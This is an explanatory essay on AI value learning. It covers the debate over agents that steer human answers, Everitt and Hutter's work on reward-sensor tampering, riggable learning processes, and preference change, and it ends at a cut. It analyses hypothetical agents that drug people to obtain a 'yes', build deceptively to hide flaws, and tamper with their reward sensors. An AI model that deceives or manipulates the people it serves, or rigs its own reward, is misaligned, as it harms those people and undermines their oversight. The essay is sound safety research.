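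Experience could correct this kind of mistake. The agent expects 40% of people under pressure to say "yes". If it presses ten people separately and all ten say "yes", its model gave that result a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Taylor asked Armstrong whether his real concern was that the agent's model would predict badly and the agent would eventually replace it. If the agent replaces the whole model with an accurate one, it learns that pressure makes answers useless and loses its reason to apply pressure. But if only its predictions improve and it interprets answers as before, it will still believe every "yes" it hears, even though it knows that pressure produces that answer.

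## Agents that predict people with one model and interpret them with another

An agent whose predictions of people improve while its interpretations stay the same becomes a two-model agent. Jessica Taylor wrote a formula for such an agent in the discussion under Armstrong's 2016 post, as a guess at what he had in mind. He told her the guess was wrong, but her formula does produce the steering incentive he had described, and it shows how much of that incentive comes from the belief that people are reliable.

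### Taylor's formula

The agent has a predictive model, P, and an interpretive model, Q. P gives the probability that a person will say s after the agent takes action a. Taylor supposed that P is good, so it correctly predicts that people given heroin will say they want it. Q holds the prior over reward functions and the assumed reliability, and the agent uses it to work out what the person wants from what she has said. In the drug example, the formula comes to

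score(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × Σ_R Q(R | s, a) × R(a)

This is the single-model formula with one change: Q has replaced P in the second factor. That change is enough to stop the probabilities of the answers from cancelling. Applying Bayes' rule inside Q turns the score into

score(a) = Σₛ [P(s | a) / Q(s | a)] × Σ_R Q(R) × Q(s | R, a) × R(a)

The ratio in square brackets is how often the agent expects to hear an answer divided by how often it would hear that answer if Q were true. If the two models agree, every ratio is 1 and the score is the action's worth under the prior. Otherwise, the agent gives too much weight to the answers that Q underestimates and too little to the ones it overestimates.

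In Taylor's version of the drug example, the agent gives or withholds the drug before hearing the answer. At r = 0.8, Q gives "yes" a probability of 44%. "Yes" adds 1 to the score of giving the drug and "no" subtracts 2, for a total of −1. If P instead predicts that everyone given the drug will say "yes", the ratio of P's probability to Q's becomes 1/0.44, or 2.27, for "yes" and 0 for "no". Giving the drug now scores +2.27 and withholding it still scores 0, so the agent gives it.

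| Assumed reliability r | Giving the drug, if P and Q agree | Giving the drug, if only P includes its effect on answers | Asking neutrally first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −1 | +1.09 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | −1 | +2.27 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −1 | +3.57 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | +5 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the two models agree about people who haven't had the drug. Above r = 0.6, the agent would rather drug the person than ask her an honest question, and its preference grows with r. At r = 1, it gains an extra 3 by drugging her, as in Armstrong's argument.

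The incentive disappears at r = 0.6 because a "yes" no longer raises the agent's belief above one half. In general, the assumed reliability has to exceed one minus the prior, so an agent that starts out 10% confident that people like the drug would need an r above 0.9. The agent can therefore have an incentive to steer people without believing that they are perfectly reliable. If it does believe this (r = 1), any prior above zero is enough. Even an agent that is 99% sure people hate the drug still scores it at +5, because it expects a single "yes" to settle the question.

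The drug also doesn't have to work on everyone. At r = 0.8, giving it breaks even when P predicts that 61% of people will say "yes", compared with 44% under Q.

The incentive comes from the disagreement between the two models, and its size depends on how reliable people are assumed to be. If Q also includes the fact that everyone given the drug says "yes", then a drugged person's "yes" carries no information. The agent's belief stays at 40% and the score returns to −1, even if Q treats undrugged people as perfectly reliable. The score is also −1 if neither model includes the drug's effect.

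This disagreement can also stop an agent from helping people. Suppose the agent is 60% confident that a person wants a certain medicine, so giving it is worth +1 under the prior. The medicine tastes so bad that everyone says "no" just after swallowing it. If P includes the taste and Q doesn't, then at r = 0.8 the agent scores the medicine at −2.27 and withholds it.

### Would anyone build one?

Taylor objected that this agent looked "really weird" and was inconsistent with the literature on inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games. She wrote that if Armstrong had this agent in mind, he should make clear that he was criticising a different design, which, as far as she knew, nobody had proposed as a good way to learn human values.

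Armstrong replied, "No, that's not it!" In his version, Q is the assumption that people always take the best action. P predicts that a person given heroin will take more and that a person not given it won't. These predictions seem contradictory only if we assume that a person either likes heroin or doesn't, whether or not she has been given it. Under Q, it is valid to conclude that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. With this compound reward, Q predicts the same behaviour as P, which removes the disagreement that Taylor's formula depends on.

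Christiano thought it was odd to have two models at all. Armstrong explained that he used P only to predict what people do, which makes it useless for finding out what they value. Q is the set of assumptions used to infer values from observed or predicted behaviour. It could assume that everything the human does is rational, or that everything the human does is random. A realistic Q would include estimates of noise, bias and knowledge.

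Christiano then asked what kind of object Q was. If it gives the probability of each action for each set of preferences, it already makes predictions, so he wondered why the agent wouldn't plan with it too. If Q is a bad model, he thought the designers must either improve it or give up on this approach. He didn't see how adding P would help and asked whether anyone had proposed it.

A two-model agent could also arise without anyone proposing it. Designers can test P by comparing its predictions with what people do. They can test Q only in part, because different combinations of wants and errors can predict the same behaviour, as in Taylor's case of people who act as though they like apples. A team that kept training its system on human behaviour would therefore keep improving P but might leave Q unchanged.

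A commenter in the same discussion said that the inventors of assistance games knew about the problem, and that one of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had talked with him about how a naive implementation goes wrong with irrational people. A better implementation might consider hypotheses that each pair a reward function with an account of the person's psychology, and calculate how likely her behaviour is under each pair. This puts what the agent knows about human error into Q, which returns the drug's score to −1.

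### Three cases from a colloquium

Earlier in 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, held a series of workshops on making AI robust and beneficial. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) lists an investigation into the theory of assistance games, led by Jan Leike and Tom Everitt of the Australian National University. Participants looked for situations where an assistance game goes wrong in the long run even though the agent has a correct model of the world and gives the best reward function some prior probability.

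They found three and traced them all to one cause. The agent assumes that the human plays the best possible strategy for her true reward function, and it keeps choosing actions under that assumption even when its own model of the world shows the assumption is false. This describes a two-model agent. Some months later, Taylor wrote that she knew of nobody advocating one. The participants weren't advocating it either, but they thought an assistance game would behave this way. They expected the agent to cope with people who err at random or have slight biases, but they worried more about other kinds of irrationality.

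In the first case, a person has circular preferences. When she sees two options at a time, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The agent considers two reward functions equally likely. B is worth 10 and C is worth 5 under one, the values are reversed under the other, and A is worth nothing under both. Showing her all three options carries a penalty of 1. The agent shows her only B and C, knowing that she will pick B, and concludes that B is worth 10. If it had shown her all three, she would have picked C more often than B. In the second case, a person wants to solve a hard mathematical puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The agent knows this, but it has to interpret her behavior as if she could solve it unaided. When she gives up, it concludes that she never wanted the solution, and it won't give a hint if doing so carries any penalty.

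Neither case requires two models. An agent with a single model that treated the person as perfectly reliable would also show only B and C, because it would expect her to pick whichever option she values at 10, and a third option would add a drawback and no benefit. It would also withhold the hint, because it would expect anyone who wanted the solution to find it unaided. In both cases the agent reaches a false conclusion, but it doesn't have to foresee her answer to choose the action that leads to that conclusion.

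### The house with hidden flaws

The third case is about manipulation. An agent builds a house, and a person then either approves it or has it torn down. If the agent builds honestly, the house is flawless 80% of the time, and any flaws are visible. The agent can also build deceptively, which always hides the flaws. It is confident that the person prefers houses she approves, but it doesn't know how she feels about deception.

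| Outcome | Worth if she minds deception | Worth if she welcomes it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest house, approved | 10 | 10 |
| Honest house, torn down | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive house, torn down | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive house, approved | −100 | +11 |

Honest building is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 in either column, since she will have a flawed house torn down. In a two-model agent, P predicts that she will approve a deceptive house, because she can't see anything wrong with it. Under Q, only a person who welcomes deception would approve, since anyone else would lose 100 by doing so. The agent therefore scores the deceptive house at 11 and builds it. It would do so for a single house, even if it began 99% sure that she minded being deceived.

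The colloquium participants explained the case differently. In their account, the cooperative solution is for the agent to build deceptively and for the human to reject the house if it is flawed. Real people don't reject flawed houses, so over time the agent concludes that they must think manipulation is wonderful. An agent with only one model could go wrong in this way, depending on the payoffs.

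Suppose the agent considers the two columns equally likely and expects the person to play perfectly. It then expects her to tear down a deceptive house if she minds and approve it if she doesn't, so a deceptive house is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 11 = 5.5. Honest building is worth 8, so with only one house to build, the agent builds it honestly.

If there are more houses to build, the first one can serve as a test. Building it deceptively loses 2.5, but the agent expects to know her attitude afterwards. If she welcomes deception, every later house is worth 11 instead of 8. If she minds, the agent goes back to building honestly. The average gain is 1.5 for each later house, so the test is worthwhile if there are at least three houses in all. The agent takes the risk because it expects her to veto a deceptive house if she minds.

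But the real person can't see the flaws. She approves the first house even though she minds deception, and the agent becomes certain that she welcomes deception. From then on it builds every house deceptively, expecting each to be worth 11 when each is worth −100. The agent correctly predicts that she will approve these houses too.

The two agents end up building the same houses, but for different reasons, so they behave differently in other conditions. Suppose each begins only 1% confident that the person welcomes deception. The two-model agent still scores a deceptive house at 11. For the single-model agent, the test now lowers its score by 7.89 and adds an average of 0.03 per later house, so it would need more than 260 later houses to justify the test. The single-model agent also expects her to refuse the house, while the two-model agent builds it expecting her to approve.

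The false assumption is about what the person can see. In an assistance game, both players observe each other's actions, but she doesn't observe the AI hiding a flaw. The participants wanted a design that detects how human psychology differs from perfect play and accounts for the difference when updating its estimate of what people want. In the house example, the AI would then learn nothing from an approval she would have given with or without the flaw.

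### Using the disagreement as an alarm

Christiano's question about why anyone would want two models already had one answer. Everitt had presented it at the same colloquium, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that co-hosted the series. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) set out to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its reward signal instead of earning reward. In their example, a chess program receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and if it is intelligent enough, it will modify its sensor to report 1 all the time.

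Their alternative, value reinforcement learning, treats the reward signal as evidence about the reward function the agent should be serving. The agent has two belief distributions. B is predictive: it gives the probability that action a leads to a state of the world w, and the probability of each sensor reading e in that state. C is interpretive. It has a prior over reward functions, and it takes every reading as exact, so that a reading of 1 means the state really is worth 1. This is the sensor's equivalent of a perfectly reliable human. The value of an action is

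V(a) = Σ B(w | a) × B(e | w) × C(R | w, e) × R(w)

where the sum runs over all states, readings and reward functions. It has the same form as Taylor's formula, with B in the place of P and C in the place of Q, and it has the same fault. Because C takes readings as exact, the agent's estimate of a state's worth always equals the reading it gets there. It therefore behaves just like an agent that maximises its readings, and it will tamper with its sensor if it can.

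In the worked example, the chess agent can either reach a neutral position, worth 0, or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to a reward function that values losing at −1 and 1/3 to one that values it at +1, so losing with the sensor intact is worth −1/3 on average. But if the agent loses and forces the sensor to read +1, C assigns probability 1 to the second reward function, and losing is worth +1. The agent therefore loses on purpose and tampers with the sensor to make it look as though its designers wanted it to lose.

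Everitt and Hutter's solution is to restrict the agent's actions. They assume that B and C assign the same probability to every reading as long as the sensor is intact, which they call the consistency assumption. The agent may take only consistency-preserving actions, which are those that lead only to states where B and C also agree. In the chess example, the probability of a +1 reading after a loss is one third under C. If the agent fixes the sensor at +1, that probability is 1 under B. The two distributions disagree, so the agent may not fix the sensor at +1.

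Their main result, Theorem 14, is that for an agent restricted in this way the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(w | a) × C(R) × R(w)

The proof uses the ratio from Taylor's formula, B(e | w) / C(e | w). The restriction sets this ratio to 1, so the readings drop out as they do for a single-model agent. This leaves the action's worth under the prior, which the agent can't raise by changing its evidence. The agent can still learn, because the restriction applies to what it expects before it acts. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief about the milk, though seeing it should. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while looking would count as tampering.

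They also considered using a single model. If a designer could specify how each state of the world distorts the signal, the agent could pursue the undistorted reward, which they thought would probably solve the problem directly. But they feared this specification would be too hard to write, since an agent may represent the world in a form its designers can't read, as a neural network does. Their two-model design doesn't require anyone to list the ways a sensor can fail. They deliberately leave information about tampering out of C, so that tampering shows up as a disagreement between C and B.

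Everitt and Hutter thought the problem went well beyond reward sensors. They wrote that inverse reinforcement learning, at least in its most straightforward implementations, also gives an agent a reason to steer the evidence toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. This counts against Taylor's view that the two-model agent was foreign to that literature, though Everitt and Hutter were describing a fault in simple implementations, not a design anyone had defended. They expected their restriction to extend to inferences from human behaviour, but left that for later work. In the drug example, the restriction would forbid giving the drug, because the probability of a "yes" is 100% under P but 44% under Q.

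They tested the idea in a toy world of 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions: intact, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 and stuck at +3. An ordinary reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The restricted agent worked out its prior over ten candidate reward functions from two states that the experimenters knew to be free of tampering. Under most settings, it could then take only actions that left the sensor intact. Because the world was so small and the agents were built to the paper's own definitions, the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests the approach.

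Some kinds of tampering pass the test. In the neutral chess position, both reward functions predict a reading of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 passes. Everitt and Hutter also describe a sensor that swaps +1 and −1 as consistent. By their definition, this is true after a loss only if the two reward functions are equally likely, since otherwise the swap changes how often each reading appears. When they are equally likely, the swap goes undetected, and an agent with such a sensor would learn the opposite of the truth. The agent would have no incentive to cause the swap, but the rule would not prevent it from doing so by accident.

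The consistency assumption is a bigger obstacle when the evidence comes from people. The interpretive model must correctly predict how often each answer occurs without interference, and it can fail to do so if it wrongly treats people as perfectly reliable. Suppose that one in three people who dislike the drug says "yes" out of politeness, even to a neutral question. P, which is trained on behaviour, predicts a "yes" 60% of the time, while Q, which assumes perfect reliability, predicts 40%. The neutral question then fails the test, just as drugging the person does, and if every question fails, the agent is not allowed to ask her anything. Tolerating a gap of 20 points would allow the question, but also any manipulation that shifted answers by 20 points or less.

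Everitt and Hutter list the effect of approximate consistency among their open questions. Their results also cover only an agent that takes one action and receives one reading, but most of the agents in the dispute learn over many rounds.

### A controller and an estimator

In a 2020 comment that Armstrong quotes in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Rohin Shah described a similar agent, which he agreed would rig its own learning. Its estimator infers rewards by a fixed rule, and its controller acts to score well on them. If designers train only the controller, it can learn things about the world that let it "trick" the estimator into moving its belief in a particular direction. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards what human evaluators rate highly, divides these roles in a similar way.

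According to Shah, the trick works only if the estimator's probabilities are badly calibrated or the controller has learned something that the estimator hasn't. Both are true in the drug example, where the estimator predicts that 44% of drugged people will say "yes" and the controller correctly predicts that all of them will. He compared finding the optimal policy in an assistance game to training both parts at once, which keeps the controller from learning more than the estimator.

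Armstrong wasn't sure what made an update rule "fixed", since every rule has to infer something from the agent's actions and observations. He took the controller to be the part that works out physical facts and the estimator to be the part that works out preferences, and saw no reason for one to be much more capable than the other when both belong to the same agent. Suppose a person would normally refuse heroin if asked at the start, but would normally say "yes" if given heroin first and then asked. In Shah's account, the controller has learned both facts and the estimator has learned neither, so the controller avoids asking at the start, forces heroin on her and then asks. Armstrong thought both parts would learn both facts together, and would then have to find a reward function that explains them.

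The outcome depends on which assumptions the estimator can revise. If it can conclude that heroin makes people's answers unreliable, it will discount the later "yes" and the agent will have no reason to force the drug on her. If it must treat every answer as true, it can only conclude that she doesn't want heroin if asked first but does want it if someone has forced it on her. Armstrong argued that once this reward function became plausible, both parts would agree that forcing heroin on her was the best policy, with "No tricking between them." Shah replied that the fault would then lie in a compound reward function, not in a rigged learning process.

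## Whether the agent can change the values it is told to learn

An estimator that assumes people are perfectly reliable must accept every answer as true. It can treat the answers either as evidence of what people want or as the definition of what they want. These two readings differ in practice only when the agent can affect the answers.

### Evidence or definition

Armstrong's post *Learning values versus indifference* describes an agent that is unsure which of two reward functions to serve. Each function has a switch, equal to 1 if that function is the right one and 0 if it isn't, and the designers have to specify what sets the switches. If they make the switch for cake equal 1 exactly when the human answers "cake", the probability that cake is right is the probability of that answer. If cake is the easier goal, the agent then gains by making that answer more likely, and it can do so without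 any false belief about people.

A commenter replied that this agent has a motive to manipulate people only because it treats "human word as truth, rather than as evidence". The commenter compared the agent to an AI that learns about human morality from button presses. If the AI takes the presses to be identical to morality, it will try to press the buttons itself. It won't if it has a causal model in which morality is one of several possible causes of a press, because it would know that it had caused the press itself and so would learn nothing about morality from it.

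The commenter thought that an agent with such a model would have no motive to manipulate, but that nobody knew how to write the model. For toy problems, designers might train it on examples of people updating their moral views correctly, but such examples would be hard to produce for the real world. Christiano had admitted a similar difficulty.

### Three kinds of learning process

Armstrong later worked out a formal version of the distinction with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg of DeepMind, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. "Online" means that the agent acts while it is still learning. It takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The full record is a history, h. A learning process, ρ, is any rule that gives the probability of each reward function after each complete history:

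P(R | h, ρ)

This definition is deliberately broad. It even covers an AI that writes its own goal on the ground, then reads and obeys it. The example comes from Armstrong's summary of the theory, *Learning and manipulating learning*.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if it works by finding out facts about the environment. There must be a rule, η, that gives the probability of each reward function in each possible environment μ. The agent's belief must then be what it gets by working out which environment it is probably in and applying that rule:

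P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

Here ξ is the agent's prior over environments. The agent's actions can affect how much it learns, but the environment already determines what there is to learn.

A weaker condition is that the process be unriggable, meaning that the agent's behaviour does not change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. This is conservation of expected evidence applied to reward functions. A process that fails this condition is riggable.

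The running example is a child choosing a career. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if banking is the right career for the child, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if medicine is. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer as final. This rule never changes, but whether the child can use it to change the values it is told to learn depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

| What the child believes beforehand | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
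|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents agree about the child's career, there is a fact to learn, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But if the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask.

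The reason for the middle row is less obvious. Suppose some fact about the world determined the right career. When the mother says "banker", the rule makes banking certain, so banking must be right in every world where she would say so, including the one where the father would say "doctor". But when the father says "doctor", the rule makes medicine certain, so medicine must be right in that same world. No fact can satisfy both requirements, so the child isn't learning any fact about the world, even though it can't shift its average belief toward either career.

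The rule treats both parents as perfectly reliable, and the table shows what happened to that assumption in the 2016 dispute. If the child really believed that neither parent could be wrong, it would have to be certain that they agreed, because two infallible advisers can't contradict each other. The first row shows this child, which is the agent Christiano defended. In the last row, the child predicts a disagreement and still accepts whichever answer it hears, so it is a two-model agent with the steering incentive that Armstrong described.

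A rule can be riggable even if it looks much more careful than the child's. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI has to find out whether people want cake or death by asking two guards, one of whom always lies. If the AI immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process is not riggable, because what that guard would say is already fixed, though half the time the AI learns the opposite of what people want. The process becomes riggable if the AI first works out which guard is truthful and accepts that guard's answer only when it is sure. The AI can become almost certain who the truthful guard is, predict an inconvenient answer, and stop investigating before it is sure enough to have to accept that answer. If it is powerful enough, it can take control of the guard and force the other answer.

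### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, by conservation of expected evidence. Theorem 4 is a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one that gives the same average reward function after every history. The agent's best behaviour depends only on those averages, so it is the same under both processes.

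The uninfluenceable version can be very odd, however. In the middle row of the parent example, the construction needs reward functions that neither parent mentioned. If both parents would say "banker", becoming a banker is worth 15 and becoming a doctor is worth −0.5. If they would disagree, the two careers are worth 5 and 0.5. When the mother says "banker", these two cases are equally likely, so the averages are 10 and 0, as the child's rule requires. The child now has a fact to learn, but neither parent ever suggested that becoming a doctor had negative value.

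A chess example shows how little the unriggable condition can guarantee. The agent plays white if a coin lands heads and black if it lands tails, and it scores 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides. The chance that it ends up rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent scores by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it normally wins half its games, swapping raises its expected score from 0.5 to 1, so it will swap and then try to lose. By Theorem 4, some uninfluenceable process would lead it to do the same.

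An unriggable learning process does prevent an agent that acts optimally from sacrificing reward with certainty (Proposition 6). An agent sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows a plan when some other plan is guaranteed to score higher under every reward function it might learn. The chess agent doesn't do this when it deliberately loses as white, because the loss still scores well under a reward function that rewards a win for black.

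Agents with riggable learning processes have no such protection. Suppose that asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking her gives a final score of 10 − 1 = 9 and asking him gives 1, so the child asks her. Yet under each reward function taken separately, asking her scores 1 lower than asking him. The child accepts this certain loss because its choice of parent determines which reward function is used.

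The earlier post *reward function learning the learning process* describes a robot whose best plan has the same defect. Every step after the robot's first action earns no reward and serves only to "justify" the reward for that action.

By Theorem 7, a process is riggable if and only if designers could relabel its reward functions, keeping the structure of the learning unchanged, so that the optimal agent sacrifices reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore behave well with its current reward functions, but it would not do so under every relabelling.

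### Asking a parent on a grid

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* also tests the parent example in simulation, on a grid four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point, the mother two squares east, money directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The money is worth 10 to a banker and the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and the agent loses 0.1 each turn. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer is final. If it asks neither parent, it keeps giving the two careers equal weight.

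The standard agent follows this rule. The counterfactual agent serves whichever career the mother would name if the agent walked straight to her, whether or not it does. Her answer counts as correct in the experiment. Both agents learn by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. The researchers ran each set-up 1,000 times.

| What the agent believes | What the standard agent learns to do | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Counterfactual agent |
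|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on an unknown career | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows the mother will say banking, but its rule doesn't make banking the right career until she says it, so the agent spends five turns walking to her and back to the money. The counterfactual agent goes straight north.

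In the second case, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor". Asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would give it 0.7. If it asks neither parent, it can count half the value of the money, which gives it 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. The process is riggable even though the parents agree, because the agent's belief without an answer doesn't match the answer it knows it would get.

In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is closer. The parents agree half the time, and then the agent does the right job and averages 5.2. When they disagree, it does the wrong job and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45.

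These scores can be calculated from the layout. The runs also show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds the bad plans on its own. The true scores depend, too, on the choice of the mother as the authority. If the researchers had chosen the father instead, the standard agent's plan in the third case would have been perfect. In the first case, its needless walk to the mother would have been a serious failure, with a true score of −0.5 against the 0.9 available from the stethoscope. The loss of 0.4 in the table is small only because the parent the agent wanted to hear from was also the authority.

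### Asking what the answer would have been

Making an agent counterfactual is a general way to stop it from influencing the values it learns. Suppose the designers tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect the contents, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write one itself. A counterfactual agent is instead told to maximise whatever reward function would have been in the envelope in an hour if it had never been switched on. It can still write its own, but that is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

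Any learning process can be repaired in this way. The designers choose a default policy, π. The right reward function in each environment is then whatever the original process would have produced there if the agent had followed π:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

To use the remedy, designers have to choose the default policy, and in the grid that choice decided which parent mattered. The agent has to estimate an answer that nobody may ever give, using a model of people that could be wrong. Someone has to define any terms in the instruction, such as "asking" and "a parent", for the machine. The designers must settle all this in advance. The four researchers warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a team that wants to correct its agent's goals later may have to give up the guarantee.

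Indifference, the older proposal in the title *Learning values versus indifference*, gives the agent a compensating reward whenever its reward function changes, so that its expected score stays constant. For example, a child that gives each career an even chance can expect a score of 5 if it goes into banking without asking. An honest answer raises this to an average of 5.5, a gain of 0.5 from learning, while a guaranteed "banker" raises it to 10, a gain of 5 from rigging. Compensation removes both gains, so the agent has no reason to ask the question or to protect the process that would answer it. Armstrong considered compensating only for the gap between 10 and 1, which would keep the desire to learn, but couldn't get this to work.

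An uninfluenceable learning process prevents an agent from changing its reward function, but it doesn't prevent the agent from harming people. A commenter under *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. If the agent is certain from the start that this reward function is the right one, nothing it does can change that belief, so the process is uninfluenceable. But the agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

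### When the wants themselves change

Christiano set aside the case in which the agent's actions change what a person wants, which can happen even when the agent's beliefs about the person are accurate throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of decision-making to cover this case. At each step, the person is in a cognitive state θ, which determines how she scores what happens. Her next cognitive state depends partly on what the agent does.

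In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If the AI maximises his total satisfaction as he feels it at each step, converting him is as good as doing nothing over two steps and better over three or more.

Bob never misreports what he wants, so an AI would be right to believe everything he said, but it would still steer him. An AI can therefore have an incentive to steer someone without falsely believing that humans are reliable, and a better human model wouldn't remove the incentive in Bob's case. The problem is which version of Bob the AI serves. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to that question and test them partly on a second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a character named Derek longs to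 be a poet but would hate it if he became one.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts Bob even when there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in her starting views, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have developed without the AI | Still pushes Derek, and forgoes improvements the AI could have helped her make |
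| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how her wants develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Serves clickbait that she later resents |
| Privileged reward | The version of her that the designers pick | Needs a moral judgement from the designers, and can still lead her away from that version |
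| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows an AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no AI. Among the plans that pass this test, it picks one for which every alternative that is better for some versions is worse for others. For Bob, the only plan that passes is to do nothing.

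The natural shifts objective is close to the envelope instruction about never switching the agent on, and has the same strengths and weaknesses. Without the AI, Derek would keep his ambition to write but never act on it. An AI that serves the wishes he would have had without it encourages him to write, and continues even once he is miserable. The AI hasn't rigged anything, since the wish it serves was Derek's own.

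No formula based only on these scores can separate good influence from bad. The scores in the conspiracy theory example could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many parents would approve of that change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive standard of optimal behaviour when preferences change, but they remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. Their examples are tiny and assume that the AI knows exactly how each action changes the person. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often real systems would run into the problem.

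Recent experiments suggest that conversation alone can shift people's values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a persuasive chatbot pushed people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements compared with a control group, and that the shifts persisted for 14 days. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a temporary shift towards personal concerns after people used large language models. The chatbot in the moral study was designed to persuade, so the study doesn't show whether an assistant trying to learn someone's values would also change them.

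*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, so it needs to distinguish disempowerment from genuine moral learning, which Carroll and colleagues' scores can't do. Its rubric counts a change of view as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her own values. This is a sensible test for a conversation, but the last condition depends on the user's judgement after her view has changed, and a converted Bob would say that his new views were authentically his.

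Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and question whether a settled preference exists before anyone asks about it. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard the equivalent death rate. On this view, asking a question helps to create the preference it seems to reveal. There would then be no neutral question to ask in the drug example, and an agent choosing between two honest wordings would partly be choosing the answer.

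Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time, and to keep those changes coherent, based on good information, free of manipulation and open to the person's approval on reflection. Designers would still have to define manipulation, the problem Armstrong faced in 2014. Defining it is harder if there is no original preference to compare the new one with.

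### What an annotator's answer is for

RLHF raises the same question of whether annotators' ratings of a model's outputs are evidence about what is good or determine what is good. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that developers rarely say which, and distinguishes three roles annotators could have.

Under the extension model, annotators try to give the rating the designers would have given, and the designers can overrule them without losing anything. Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they didn't know, either a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or what the wider community thinks. Under the authority model, the annotators' decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers disagree with it.

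Each role calls for a different system. Coyne reads OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT as extension, because the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. Anthropic's 2022 work fits the evidence model better, since it let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Disagreement among annotators is usually noise under extension, but when the annotators represent a divided public, it may be what the developers should record.

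Mixing the roles can defeat the purpose of both. A company can't claim that its annotators speak for the public if it removes those who disagree with its staff. Evidence and authority combine more easily, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are randomly selected citizens. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing a role for each, since annotators who are vaguely told to check that an output is "harmless" have to guess whose standard to apply.

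The authority model comes closest to treating a person's word as a definition. This need not be a mistake there, since a legislature's vote does make the law. But if a rating makes an output right, a system that can influence the raters gains by doing so, as a child does by choosing which parent to ask. Coyne argues that annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public. This requirement stops anyone from picking the raters who will give the easiest answer, but it doesn't stop a system from influencing the raters after they are selected.

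## Preferences that seem to depend on being manipulated

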